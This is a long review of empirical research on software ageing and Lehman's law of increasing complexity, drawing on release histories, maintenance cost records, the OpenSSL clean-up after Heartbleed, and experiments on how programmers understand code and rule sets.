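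Totals have the opposite drawback, because they almost always rise as a program grows. This is clearest when the measure is a plain count. *The Secret Life of a Process Description* (2014) covers 604 versions of the V-Modell, a written model of how to run development projects. It measures complexity as the number of entities in the model, which rose from about 850 to more than 1,000. By that definition, increasing complexity is the same as growth, which Lehman's sixth law already covers.

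### What happened to the code

Israeli and Feitelson found that average cyclomatic complexity in Linux was falling. Herraiz and colleagues explain that developers kept adding small functions, which lowered the average, as in the example above. The kernel's maintainability index, a score that combines measures of length and branching, was improving. Israeli and Feitelson judged that Linux contradicted the second law but obeyed most of the others.

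Neamtiu and colleagues tested the law on nine open-source programs written in C, with 705 releases and a combined history of 108 years. The programs included the database SQLite, the mail server Sendmail and Samba, which lets Windows and Unix computers work together. The researchers used three basic measures: the average number of calls a function makes to other functions, cyclomatic complexity, and common coupling, which occurs when modules share the same global data. For the last two, they calculated a total and a "normalised" value, which is the total divided by the number of possible pairs of modules.

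| Measure | Programs in which it rose | Programs in which it fell | No clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per function | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total common coupling | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised common coupling | 1 | 8 | 0 |

They concluded that the law does not hold for all of the programs, but the normalised figures are weak support for that conclusion. When a program grows from 100 modules to 200, the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples, as in the earlier example. If each module then shares data with nine others instead of five, the number of coupled pairs rises from 250 to 900, but the normalised coupling falls from 5.1 to 4.5 per cent. The measure shows an improvement even though a programmer who changes a module has nearly twice as many others to check.

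The effect is extreme in Samba, which grew from 2 modules in its first release to 479 in its last. The number of possible module pairs rose from 1 to 114,481 while the code became only about 190 times longer, so normalised coupling would have fallen no matter how carelessly the developers worked. The decline in calls per function is better evidence against the law because that measure does not have this bias, but it covers only part of what makes code complex.

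The same team's first study, of seven programs, had reached the opposite conclusion and confirmed the second law, according to *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications* (Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016).

Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou studied 30 PHP web applications, including WordPress and Drupal, over 5 to 77 versions each. They divided cyclomatic complexity by the number of lines, because the total would rise with size. The result, roughly the number of decisions per line, fell in 12 projects, rose in 6 and had no clear trend in the other 12. They concluded that the law does not hold in practice for these applications. But they suggested that careful maintenance had kept complexity down, in which case their results do not contradict the law.

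To test the seventh law (declining quality), they used coupling, the number of other classes that an average class depends on. (A class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it.) Coupling, by contrast, rose in 12 projects and fell in only 4. In five projects, including WordPress, decisions per line fell while coupling rose. Structural complexity includes dependencies as well as branches, so it is hard to argue that these five programs simply became less complex.

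For glibc, Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues used lines per file as a proxy for complexity, reasoning that a longer file is more complex, other things being equal. The median file grew until about 1998 and then stayed the same length. The mean kept rising until about 2005 because a small number of large files continued to grow. The researchers considered the median more representative and concluded that the developers had kept complexity under control. By their measure, though, the largest files kept getting more complex until about 2005.

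Darcy and colleagues took dependencies into account. They measured complexity in 108 fairly small SourceForge projects by multiplying coupling by lack of cohesion, the degree to which the contents of a module are unrelated. According to Mens, complexity stayed the same in 53 projects, rose in 38 and fell in 17. Of the 53 projects with no change, 43 had not grown either, so they provide little evidence of what happens when people keep extending a program. Among the projects that did grow, ten stayed the same and 11 became less complex. Programs can therefore grow without becoming more complex, but overall, increases in complexity were more than twice as common as decreases.

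Complexity can also move to where researchers are not measuring it. Mens describes a study by Sangwan and colleagues of three Java projects. When the developers simplified individual functions and classes, complexity tended to reappear in the relations between packages, which are groups of classes. When they simplified the relations between packages, it moved back into the functions and classes. Average complexity per function could therefore fall while a program's overall structure got worse.

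Few researchers have been able to measure the code of proprietary programs, to which Lehman's laws originally applied. Manduchi and Taliercio did so for a Java application at a nuclear fusion laboratory. Mens reports that nobody restructured the application and that its complexity increased from release to release, as the second law predicts. The study covers only one program, but it is unusual because the researchers knew whether any restructuring had taken place.

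Much more recently, Torres, Baltes and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*, took up the idea of measuring complexity as entropy, which Belady and Lehman had hoped to do in the 1970s. Their sample was 95 open-source Java projects, and they measured the code after every commit (a recorded set of edits), 294,028 commits in all. The entropy of a file is

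*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the file that each distinct word makes up. A file that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2 bits, and one that uses eight words equally often has 3. Entropy therefore rises with the variety of the vocabulary. The researchers also calculated a structural version from the syntax tree, a diagram of how the elements of the code fit inside one another.

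Total entropy trended upward in about 98 per cent of the projects. Entropy per file rose at first and then levelled off in 73 projects, kept rising in 21, and was almost constant in one. Torres and colleagues regard these results as mostly in agreement with the second law. They add that the levelling off usually began only 30 to 50 per cent of the way through a project's history.

Total entropy is weak support for the claim that complexity grows with age, because a new file almost always adds some entropy. Changes in entropy were most closely related to the net number of lines added, with an average correlation of 0.61 for individual files, and only weakly to cyclomatic complexity. Entropy per file is more informative, and in most projects, as in glibc, it rises early and then levels off.

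Entropy may also be a poor measure of structure. Shuffling all the words in a file would make it unreadable without changing its word entropy. The structural version depends on how the code fits together, but it does not record which files depend on which others.

### The tally of 2013

In their 2013 review, Herraiz and colleagues tallied the main tests on open-source software. The tally includes several of the studies above, a follow-up by Godfrey and Tu, and studies by Robles and colleagues, by Herraiz with other co-authors, and by Vasa. It also includes a review by Bauer and Pizka, who assessed eight projects by their working methods and general design without measuring the code.

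| Study | Programs | What the researchers measured | Second law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and Tu (2000) | Linux | Size | Against |
| Godfrey and Tu (2001) | 4 | Size | Against |
| Bauer and Pizka (2003) | 8 | No measurements | For |
| Robles and colleagues (2005) | 19 | Size | Against |
| Herraiz and others (2006) | 13 | Size | Partly against |
| Koch (2005, 2007) | 8,621 | Size | Against |
| Israeli and Feitelson (2010) | Linux | Size, complexity and quality | Against |
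| Vasa (2010) | 40 | Size and complexity | Against |
| Neamtiu and colleagues | 9 | Size, complexity and defects | Against |

All nine entries support the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Such support is easy to find because researchers choose programs that have had many releases, but a program can change a great deal without getting bigger, so the finding on growth is still meaningful. Eight of the nine entries are wholly or partly evidence against the law of increasing complexity.

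The eight studies that count against the law are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five of them measured only size. In those five, the conclusion that complexity was not rising is based on the observation that growth was not slowing, which is not enough if the number of contributors was also rising. The other three measured complexity, but the Linux average fell because many small functions were added, and the results of Neamtiu and colleagues depend heavily on whether one uses totals or normalised values. The only study that supports the law made no measurements, so it is weak evidence too.

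Herraiz and colleagues interpret the tally somewhat inconsistently. They write that research on open-source software shows the second law to be "not valid", but shortly afterwards they say it is unclear whether the laws other than continuing change and growth are invalid. The second statement is closer to what the evidence supports.

Whether complexity grows as programs age depends mainly on the kind of complexity. Total complexity rises in almost every program that grows, as one would expect. In open-source programs, the average function or line of code does not usually become more complex, and in many of them it becomes simpler. This is evidence against the idea that every part of a program gradually decays with age. The evidence on dependencies is more favourable to Lehman. Three times as many PHP projects showed a rise in coupling per class as showed a fall, and Darcy's measure, which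 includes coupling, rose more often than it fell. Programmers need to know about dependencies to predict the effects of a change, so these results probably matter more for understanding a whole system than the averages for functions and lines of code do.

### Clean-up, missing programs and the people who maintain them

Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether complexity in glibc had levelled off after 1998 because the law did not hold or because developers had worked to keep it down. Developers were still changing the code all the time, and some of those changes may well have been clean-up, but the team would probably have had to go through the commits one by one to find out.

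The size of a commit does not reliably indicate its purpose. One of the largest commits in glibc's history changed 4,869 files in July 2001 but only updated the licence notice. Other large commits combined unrelated work by several developers, from new functions to spelling corrections. An automated search for large commits would return all of these along with any real restructuring.

Neamtiu and colleagues found in related work that programmers rarely take steps intended to reduce complexity. When complexity fell, it was a by-product of large-scale redesign. If the same is true elsewhere, many of the flat or falling averages result less from anti-regressive work than from the addition of small, simple functions. That would weaken the usual defence of the second law, which is that programmers must have worked to keep complexity down.

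The choice of programs probably makes the results look better than they would for software in general. Torres and colleagues accepted only projects with more than 1,000 commits, more than 1,000 users who had marked them as favourites, and at least one commit in the previous month. Neamtiu and colleagues also required active maintenance, and Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou picked their larger projects partly because developers had recommended them for their quality. These criteria are sensible for finding programs with long histories, but the resulting samples leave out any program that became so tangled that its maintainers gave up. They also leave out the old government systems on GAO's list, whose code is not public.

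Release histories contain even less about what the maintainers understood. Gonzalez-Barahona and colleagues found no sign that glibc had become harder to change, because the library kept growing without a proportionate increase in the core team. That growth is evidence of the developers' output, and the number of lines could have been the same whether they understood the whole library or added code around parts they were afraid to change.

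## Maintenance records: what complexity costs and what clean-up achieves

The number of lines of code a team adds does not show how hard the work was, but some companies also keep time sheets, fault reports and a record of every change. Researchers can use these records to test whether complex code takes longer to change and breaks more often, and to see what happens after a clean-up.

### Code decay in a telephone exchange

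*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) uses the complete change history of the software for a telephone switching system. The software was 15 years old and contained about 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. The developers felt almost unanimously that the code was getting harder to maintain, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was true.

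They called code decayed if it was harder to change than it should be, judging this by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. They acknowledged that "should be" is difficult to define. Some code is hard to change because its task is hard, and users may ask for more difficult changes over time. One of their examples of decay is the arrival of mobile phones. The original designers had assumed that each subscriber's phone stays in one place, so changes to support mobile phones went against the design and made later changes harder too.

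The researchers analysed one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files. In well-organised code most changes should affect only one place, so they measured how often a change touched more than one file. The probability of this more than doubled, from under 2 per cent in 1989 to over 5 per cent in 1996. They also mapped which modules developers tended to change together. In 1988 the map contained two separate clusters, of 11 and 26 modules. By 1996 the clusters had merged, which suggests that parts designed to be independent no longer were.

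Both signs could have other causes. Eick and colleagues concede that growth alone could account for some of the change. One of the organisations working on the system had also stopped giving each module an owner and begun letting a feature's developers make changes wherever they needed to, which could spread changes more widely even if the code's structure stayed the same. The two signs also did not worsen together, since the clusters merged mostly during 1989, the year in which changes were least likely to touch several files.

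The researchers had more success in predicting faults. Their best model predicts a module's faults from its past changes, giving more weight to large changes and less to old ones. A change made a year ago counts for 47 per cent as much as the same change made today, and one made two years ago for 22 per cent. Adding the module's size or complexity did not improve the predictions. In a second, weaker model, code that was a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults. These findings fit Lehman's later wording of the second law, in which a program grows more complex because it is changed, not because time passes.

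Eick and colleagues concluded that changes cause faults. That is plausible, but the difficulty of a module's job could also cause both the repeated changes and the faults.

Their evidence on effort is weaker because they had hours of work for only 54 features, such as call waiting. Features that touched more files took more effort, but features with more individual edits seemed to take less, which makes little sense. About five unusual features appear to have produced that second effect, and the model lost nearly half of its explanatory power when the effect was left out. The researchers found the evidence for decay persuasive on the whole, but saw no "dramatic, widespread decay" in a successful product that developers could still extend.

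Graves and Mockus (1998), in *Inferring Change Effort from Configuration Management Databases*, estimated the effort for single changes to the same system. They used 2,794 changes that 11 experienced developers completed over 45 months. The time sheets gave only each developer's monthly total, so Graves and Mockus first divided each total equally among the changes that the developer had open. They then fitted a model that predicted a change's effort from its size, purpose, date and developer, adjusted the division to match, and repeated these steps until the estimates converged.

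They found that a change took about 20 per cent more effort than a similar one begun a year earlier. At that rate, effort doubles in just under four years. But the margin of error runs from 5 to 39 per cent a year, so doubling could take from about 2 to 14 years. The method also attributes all of a developer's time to changes. If meetings and other duties had taken up more of each month over the years, changes would have seemed to get harder even if they had not.

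### What complex code cost a bank

Banker, Datar and colleagues (1990), in *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs*, put a price on complexity. This working paper, which preceded a journal article of 1993, covers 65 maintenance projects on 17 COBOL systems at a large American bank. An average project took about a thousand hours. The researchers allowed for the size of each task, the developers' skill and their experience with the system, among other things, and then estimated how much three features of the code added to the hours:

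| Feature of the code | Effect on a project of average size | Extra cost when the feature is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Average module size | 0.6 hours less for each extra statement | 10% |
| Average procedure size | 15 hours more for each statement above or below 45 | 30% |
| Long-distance jumps | 140 hours more for each extra percentage point of statements | 15% |

A procedure here is a block of code within a module, and "unfavourable" means one standard deviation worse than the bank's average. The jumps are GOTO statements that send the computer to a distant part of the module, so a reader has to keep several places in mind at once. Banker and colleagues estimated that high complexity accounted for about 30 per cent of the bank's maintenance costs. This technical debt cost the bank several million dollars a year.

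Procedures could be too short as well as too long. Systems whose procedures were one standard deviation shorter than average cost about 25 per cent more to maintain, presumably because programmers had to follow the logic through more pieces. In the release histories, average complexity often fell because developers added many small functions. At this bank, breaking code into ever smaller pieces would also have lowered average complexity, but it would eventually have raised maintenance costs. The figure of 45 statements comes from COBOL programs of the 1980s, and the best size is probably different in other languages.

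The projects also do not show what would have happened if the bank had cleaned up a given system. Some of its major systems dated from the mid-1970s, and staff generally considered these the worst designed. Older systems may also have had poorer documentation and fewer of their original programmers left, and either could have raised costs.

Gill and Kemerer (1991), in *Cyclomatic complexity density and software maintenance productivity*, divided cyclomatic complexity by the number of statements to separate the code's complexity from its length. In their small pilot sample, this ratio was a useful predictor of maintainers' productivity. Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou used nearly the same ratio for their PHP applications.

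### How size confounds the comparison

Code smells are signs of poor design, such as duplicated code or a class that does too many jobs. If they make code harder to maintain, developers should spend longer on files that have them. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, using four Java systems that did the same job but came from different companies. They hired six developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on each system, which took each person three to four weeks. A plug-in in the developers' code editor recorded how long they spent on each file.

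Sjøberg and colleagues investigated 12 code smells and found that none was associated with significantly more effort after adjusting for file size and the number of changes to the file. One smell, in which a class inherits features it does not use, was associated with less effort. File size and the number of changes accounted for almost all the variation that the model explained.

An invented example shows how size can create a link between smells and effort. Suppose that a long file takes 10 hours to maintain and a short one 2 hours, whether or not it has a smell:

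| Files | Hours per file | Files with a smell | Files without a smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 long files | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 short files | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The files with a smell take 8.4 hours on average and the others 3.6. Comparing only these averages would suggest that smells more than double the work, although they make no difference at all. The importance of a class can mislead in the same way. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* points out that a class at the core of a system may have both smells and faults simply because of its role.

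Allowing for size can also hide some of the harm that bad design does. If a programmer copies the same 50 lines into a file five times, the file gets longer, and a later correction may need five edits instead of one. A model that holds length and the number of edits constant then leaves out much of that harm. The result of Sjøberg and colleagues therefore means that smells add little information about effort once size and the number of changes are known. This is useful to a manager deciding what to measure, but it does not mean that bad design is harmless. The study also measured time file by file, so if a badly designed file made a developer read three others, the extra time was counted under those three.

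The study by Banker and colleagues has a similar problem. They controlled for the number of lines each project changed or created, but tangled code may be why a project had to change so many. Their estimate could therefore be too low.

Later work has not settled the matter. Chowdhury et al. (2022) argue that code measures can provide insight into maintenance effort, provided the models account for the size of methods (the functions within a class). *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a recent review of 38 studies, found that smells in the overall design were linked to faults more consistently than smells within single methods, but that evidence on measured effort was still inconsistent.

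### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

To test the exception in Lehman's second law, "unless work is done", researchers need a program that developers cleaned up little for years and then a great deal. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, nearly fits this description.

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from other people's computers. At the time the project had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations, and nearly 1,500 unanswered issue reports. By December the project had 15 members, four of them paid to work on it full time. In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, Walden (2020) measured the code before and after the new team began a major clean-up in February 2015. He fitted one trend line to the 25 months before the clean-up began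 and another to the 25 months after, and looked for a jump or a change of slope between them.

OpenSSL's code shrank by about 12,000 statements, or 11 per cent, and much of the reduction came from deletion alone. In the 25 months after Heartbleed, developers removed 315 files in commits that did nothing else. The deleted code included support for obsolete computers and an insecure old protocol. Average cyclomatic complexity dropped by 7 per cent and then kept falling. A developer told Walden in an interview that the team did not use code measures to direct its work, so the improvement probably did not come from trying to meet a target.

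Some of the other figures are less convincing. The deepest nesting of loops and conditions fell from 13 levels to 7 in the month the team reformatted all of its code. Reformatting should not change the code's logic, so part of that fall may come from how the measuring tool handled the old layout. The developers also began writing shorter functions, which lowers the average by itself.

The code began growing again in 2016 as developers added features such as a new version of the encryption protocol, and the version released in 2018 was larger than any before it. But average complexity was still falling in December 2019, when Walden's data end, and the formatting had become only slightly less consistent. The clean-up was only part of the reason, because the team had also introduced a style guide, compulsory reviews of new code and many more automatic tests.

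OpenSSL is good evidence that clean-up can reduce complexity in a program that people are still extending, but weaker evidence that complexity rises without it. In the 25 months before the clean-up, average cyclomatic complexity rose so slowly that the trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Either the code had become complex much earlier, or the project had too little activity for the effect to appear.

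Heartbleed also exposed a weakness in studies that use faults as a sign of decay. People reported 91 security flaws in OpenSSL between 2014 and 2016, compared with about four a year before Heartbleed, but only five were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were already there, but nobody had looked hard enough to find them.

### Redesign, upkeep and admitted ageing

The web browser Mozilla went through a more deliberate redesign in 1998, soon after Netscape published its code. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, measured coupling by the share of files that a change to an average file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. The first public version of Mozilla was much more tightly coupled than Linux by this measure, but the redesigned version was less coupled. This is a stronger result than a fall in average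 complexity per function, because it concerns dependencies between files. However, later changes could raise coupling again, and the measure does not show how many hours the redesign saved.

It is harder to find out how much of a team's effort normally goes on such work. For the switching system, Graves and Mockus worked out the purpose of each change from the developer's description, and estimated that restructuring and clean-up took 1.4 times as much effort as new code of the same size. Fixing a fault took 1.8 times as much. Because developers wrote the descriptions when they made the changes, this method could also supply the record of clean-up hours that a proper test of the second law needs.

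Developers sometimes admit in writing that this work has not been done. In the switching system, they often called a clumsy shortcut a "kludge" in the description of the change. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (Sridharan, Mäntylä and Rantala, 2025) reports that comments in more than 9,000 open-source projects were searched for admissions that code had become outdated, and that more than 21 per cent of the projects contained them. One developer wrote of some old definitions that "we'll probably keep them forever anyway for backwards compatibility".

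It is hard to tell from that percentage how common ageing is, because many developers leave old code in place without commenting on it, and a careful team may write more such comments than a careless one. Outdated code can be simple and still burden maintainers, who have to work out whether anything depends on it before they can remove it. It can also be dangerous. Sridharan and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $460 million in less than an hour because of outdated code.

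### Slow changes and poor understanding

If changes to a program take longer every year, its maintainers may understand it less well or may be testing it more thoroughly. Changes to the switching system had to pass inspections and several rounds of tests, and the company held to fixed deadlines and quality standards. Developers could have recorded the same hours whether they were unsure of the code or merely cautious.

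Quick changes don't prove understanding either. Eick and colleagues list time pressure among the causes of decay because it leads programmers to make changes without fully understanding how they will affect the rest of the system. The time sheet shows few hours for such a change, and the extra work it causes appears later under someone else's name. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, the 1998 paper behind their fault models, defined decayed code as code whose structure makes it unnecessarily difficult to understand or change, but measured the decay by counting faults.

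A few details in the records point more directly to comprehension. Graves and Mockus found that a change twice as large took only about 20 per cent more effort. They suggested that small changes can take a lot of time at the start, while the developer finds the right place to make them. Eick and colleagues explain that changes across many files take more effort partly because each developer knows only some of the code and has to ask colleagues about the rest. Both explanations plausibly describe what happens when developers don't understand the whole system, but the researchers inferred them from the pattern of hours and did not observe anyone searching or asking.

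A 1989 experiment by Gibson and Senn suggests that asking the maintainers would not be enough. According to *Estimating the costs of software maintenance tasks* (2003), a review of such research, Gibson and Senn had professional programmers change three differently structured versions of one COBOL system. Better structure reduced the total time and the number of errors, though not on every task. The programmers did not notice the differences in structure, and they could not separate the difficulty of the system from the difficulty of the task.

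## Experiments with people reading code and rules

Maintenance records contain the hours a change took, but not what the programmer understood. In an experiment, researchers can give several people the same program and task, record what they read, and check whether their answers or changes are right. To fit the task into one session, researchers have to use much smaller programs than companies maintain.

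### Reading the whole program or only part of it

In *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database. (The work first appeared in 1986, and later researchers usually cite it by that date and under the name of its co-author David Littman.) Some of the programmers used a systematic strategy, tracing the flow of data through the program to learn how it worked as a whole before changing it. Others used an as-needed strategy and studied only the parts they thought they would have to change.

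The systematic readers changed the program successfully and the as-needed readers did not. Letovsky and colleagues explain that the as-needed readers missed interactions between parts of the program because they had not learned how those parts affected one another. But the programmers chose their own strategies, and careful people may both read more and make fewer mistakes for other reasons, such as checking their work.

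The program was also only about 200 lines long. Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, compared the two strategies on a 3,600-line library system written in Java. In a six-hour session, 38 computer science students made two changes to it. The first was to remove all references to ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and the second was more complex. The students could choose whether to study the program first.

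| | Systematic (22 students) | As-needed (16 students) |
|---|---|---|
| First change correct | 82% | 62% |
| Second change correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time, first change | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Median time, second change | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |

The systematic readers started more slowly but were faster on the second change, and the median total time was about the same for both groups. This result agrees with the older one but is much less clear-cut. Sixteen of the 22 systematic readers and 8 of the 16 as-needed readers made both changes correctly, so four more successes would have put the as-needed group slightly ahead. Studying the program first did not prevent some common mistakes. Fifteen students removed too much or too little from the statement that searched for books by title, author or ISBN, and eight of them were systematic readers.

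Experienced programmers may not read systematically once a program is longer than a few pages. In Koenemann and Robertson's *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), 12 programmers with 4 to 15 years of experience changed a text formatter written in 636 lines of Pascal. None of them tried to understand the whole program. On average they looked at about a fifth of its procedures and functions, and never came across the names of another 24 per cent. They mostly did well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the code. They could not run their changes, and the researchers thought that doing so would have made most of the missed interactions obvious.

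Koenemann and Robertson argue that systematic reading takes too long as programs grow. If a programmer could read and understand 1,000 lines an hour, which is surely optimistic, a million-line program would take more than half a working year, and the telephone switching software with 100 million lines would take about 55 years. Maintainers of large systems therefore have to read selectively, whatever the advantages of reading everything, and what they miss matters a great deal.

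### One intention in several places

In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) define a plan as a technique that a programmer uses to carry out an intention. Readers usually recognise a plan if all its lines are next to each other. If the lines are far apart, the plan is delocalised, and a reader who sees one of them has to guess what it is for.

In one experiment, six professional programmers were videotaped working on a personnel database program of about 300 lines of Fortran. The program could delete a record, and they had 90 minutes to add a command for restoring it. They had documentation, which some of them considered better than average. Three finished.

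One of them used the code for deleting a record as a model for the new command, and came to this line:

NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1

According to the documentation, NCHNGE contained the number of changes to the database in the current session. The programmer wondered whether restoring a record was a change, decided that it was, and copied the line. But the program counted changes only to decide whether it needed to save the database at the end of the session. The line that made this decision was in the main routine, which he was not looking at. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the new command should have subtracted 1:

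| Action | NCHNGE in his version | NCHNGE in a correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Session begins | 0 | 0 |
| User deletes a record | 1 | 1 |
| User restores it | 2 | 0 |
| Session ends | Program saves the database | Program has nothing to save |

A second line caused more confusion. It set IREC, the variable that held the current record's position, to 0 after the program marked a record as deleted. Four of the six programmers visibly reacted to this line. One traced the variable through the code and found the reason. If a user asked for the same record twice in a row, the program normally skipped the search and reused the old position, and setting IREC to 0 prevented this after a deletion. A more experienced programmer decided at once that 0 meant "no such record", which matched the documentation. This guess was reasonable but wrong, and his version of the program ran unnecessary searches.

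Both mistakes made the program do extra work without giving the user a wrong answer. A test that checked only the answers would have missed both, so Koenemann and Robertson may be too optimistic about what programmers would notice by running their changes. Letovsky and Soloway recommended documenting why a variable exists as well as what it contains. They believed this would have prevented the first mistake but did not test it with another group.

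The evidence is detailed but comes from only six people. It shows why local understanding is not enough to change a program safely. Any programmer can explain what NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1 does, and the line adds nothing to the program's cyclomatic complexity because it contains no decision. Production rules that affect one another through stored facts can also spread one intention over several places. Soloway later studied the maintenance of XCON, a large rule base.

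### Do complexity measures predict understanding?

Researchers could use complexity measures in place of experiments if the measures captured how hard code is to understand. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures on professional developers. The measures included lines of code, cyclomatic complexity, the readability of comments and the developers' own experience. None accurately represented how well the developers understood the code, according to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020). Scalabrino's team repeated the study with a larger sample and got the same result. Combining several measures worked better but still did not fully capture understanding.

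Other researchers have found some connection. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* also describes a study in which cyclomatic complexity and the depth of nested blocks correlated significantly with students' results on exam questions about tracing code. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability. A Study of Complexity Metrics* (2023), developers tended to rate classes with higher complexity scores as harder to understand, and the correlation was moderate. But that study measured the developers' opinions of the code, not whether they understood it.

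These conflicting results may come partly from how researchers measure understanding. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared 14 common measures. They started with eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines from open-source projects. Five professional software engineers ranked the methods from easiest to hardest in three rounds. Between rounds, they could see one another's reasons and revise their rankings. The engineers contradicted one another on 13 of the 28 pairs of methods at first and on 4 at the end.

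The researchers then gave the same eight methods to 44 computer science students. For each method, the students described what it did, worked out what it would return for a given input, answered a question about its syntax, and rated its difficulty. One syntax question was whether a particular constant appeared in a condition. Arvan and colleagues ranked the methods by each kind of result and compared these rankings with the experts' ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

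*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 28 pairs, a correlation of 0.86 means the rankings agree on 26 pairs and disagree on 2, since (26 − 2) / 28 ≈ 0.86.

| Result from the students | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to work out the output | 0.86 |
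| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
| Rating of the method's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time to answer the syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness of the syntax answer | −0.37 |

People can therefore answer questions about a program's text without finding it any easier to work out what the program does. Arvan and colleagues advise caution about earlier findings that rely on syntax questions. Their results also affect how to interpret tests of complexity measures, because even a good measure of complexity will correlate poorly with a bad measure of understanding.

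Their standard is imperfect, though, because it consists of five people's opinions about eight methods, and an expert can misjudge how difficult code is. Only the five strongest correlations were statistically significant. The time measures show how hard code is to work out, but they don't measure whether the reader got it right, and a maintainer who quickly reaches a wrong conclusion can do a lot of damage.

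For the release histories, the main consequence is that a rise or fall in a complexity measure is only weak evidence about understanding.

### How well people understand code they wrote themselves

Most of these experiments use code their readers have never seen. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) checked 95 code comprehension experiments catalogued by Wyrich and others, and found none that tested people on their own code. Researchers had studied students' understanding of their own programs, but had done less work on other developers. In 2018, Jacob Krüger and colleagues studied how familiar developers remained with their own code over time, but relied on the developers' self-assessments. Krüger and Hebig also asked factual questions about the systems in a 2020 interview study.

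Self-assessment is a poor way to measure forgetting, because developers who have forgotten why a line exists may not realise there is anything to remember. Similarly, the programmer who misread IREC was satisfied with his explanation.

Oertel and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant had three small tasks, such as calculating grades from percentages or the total of an invoice. They solved one alone and one with a chatbot based on a language model, and only read the description of the third.

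The experimenter then planted errors in all three solutions, for example by changing a plus to a minus or altering a condition. The participants had to find the errors without running the code. They had not known this test was coming, so they had no special reason to memorise their solutions.

| | Own code | Code written with a language model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
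| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |

Participants took about 2.7 times as long to find each error in unseen code as in their own. Memory seems to have helped a lot, because they reported finding 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent in code written with a language model.

The comparison with unseen code probably exaggerates the advantage of having written the code. Participants had worked out how to solve the other two problems, but the unseen code solved a problem that was also new to them. It also contained five errors instead of four. Comparing participants' own code with the model's is fairer, and the difference is much smaller.

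Even so, people missed more than one in nine of the errors in short methods they had written earlier in the same session, although they had rated their understanding of this code at a median of 5 out of 5. They were tested while their memory was fresh, so the results do not show how much of their advantage would remain after six months or ten years. Researchers could find out by retesting the same people in the same way after different intervals, preferably on code they had not looked at in between.

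### Tables, trees and lists of rules

Experiments on reading rules come mostly from machine learning, where researchers want people to be able to check how a computer model reaches its decisions. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) proposes a testable definition of comprehensibility, in which one set of rules is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. This definition covers only part of understanding a whole system, because it leaves out predicting the effects of changing the rules.

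In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared different ways of presenting the same kind of decision. Suppose that a bank refuses anyone who has failed to repay a loan, and otherwise lends to people who earn more than 30,000 a year. As an ordered list of rules, this is:

1. IF the applicant has failed to repay a loan, THEN refuse.
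2. ELSE IF the applicant earns more than 30,000, THEN accept.
3. ELSE refuse.

A decision tree would begin with the question about past loans and branch to the question about income only if the answer was no. A decision table lists every combination:

| Failed to repay a loan? | Earns more than 30,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Accept |
| No | No | Refuse |

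*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that Huysmans and colleagues found people preferred decision tables and used them more accurately in a credit-scoring task. Tables have an advantage here because a reader only has to find the right row. But they grow quickly. A full table with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 rows, so this result may not apply to larger sets of rules unless many of the rows can be merged.

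Different formats worked best in other experiments, as *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which trees worked better than tables for following investment strategies, and another in which structured if-then-else text worked better than either for identifying specific conditions. The tasks differed, so the results may not conflict, but they give little reason to think that IF-THEN rules are always the easiest form to read.

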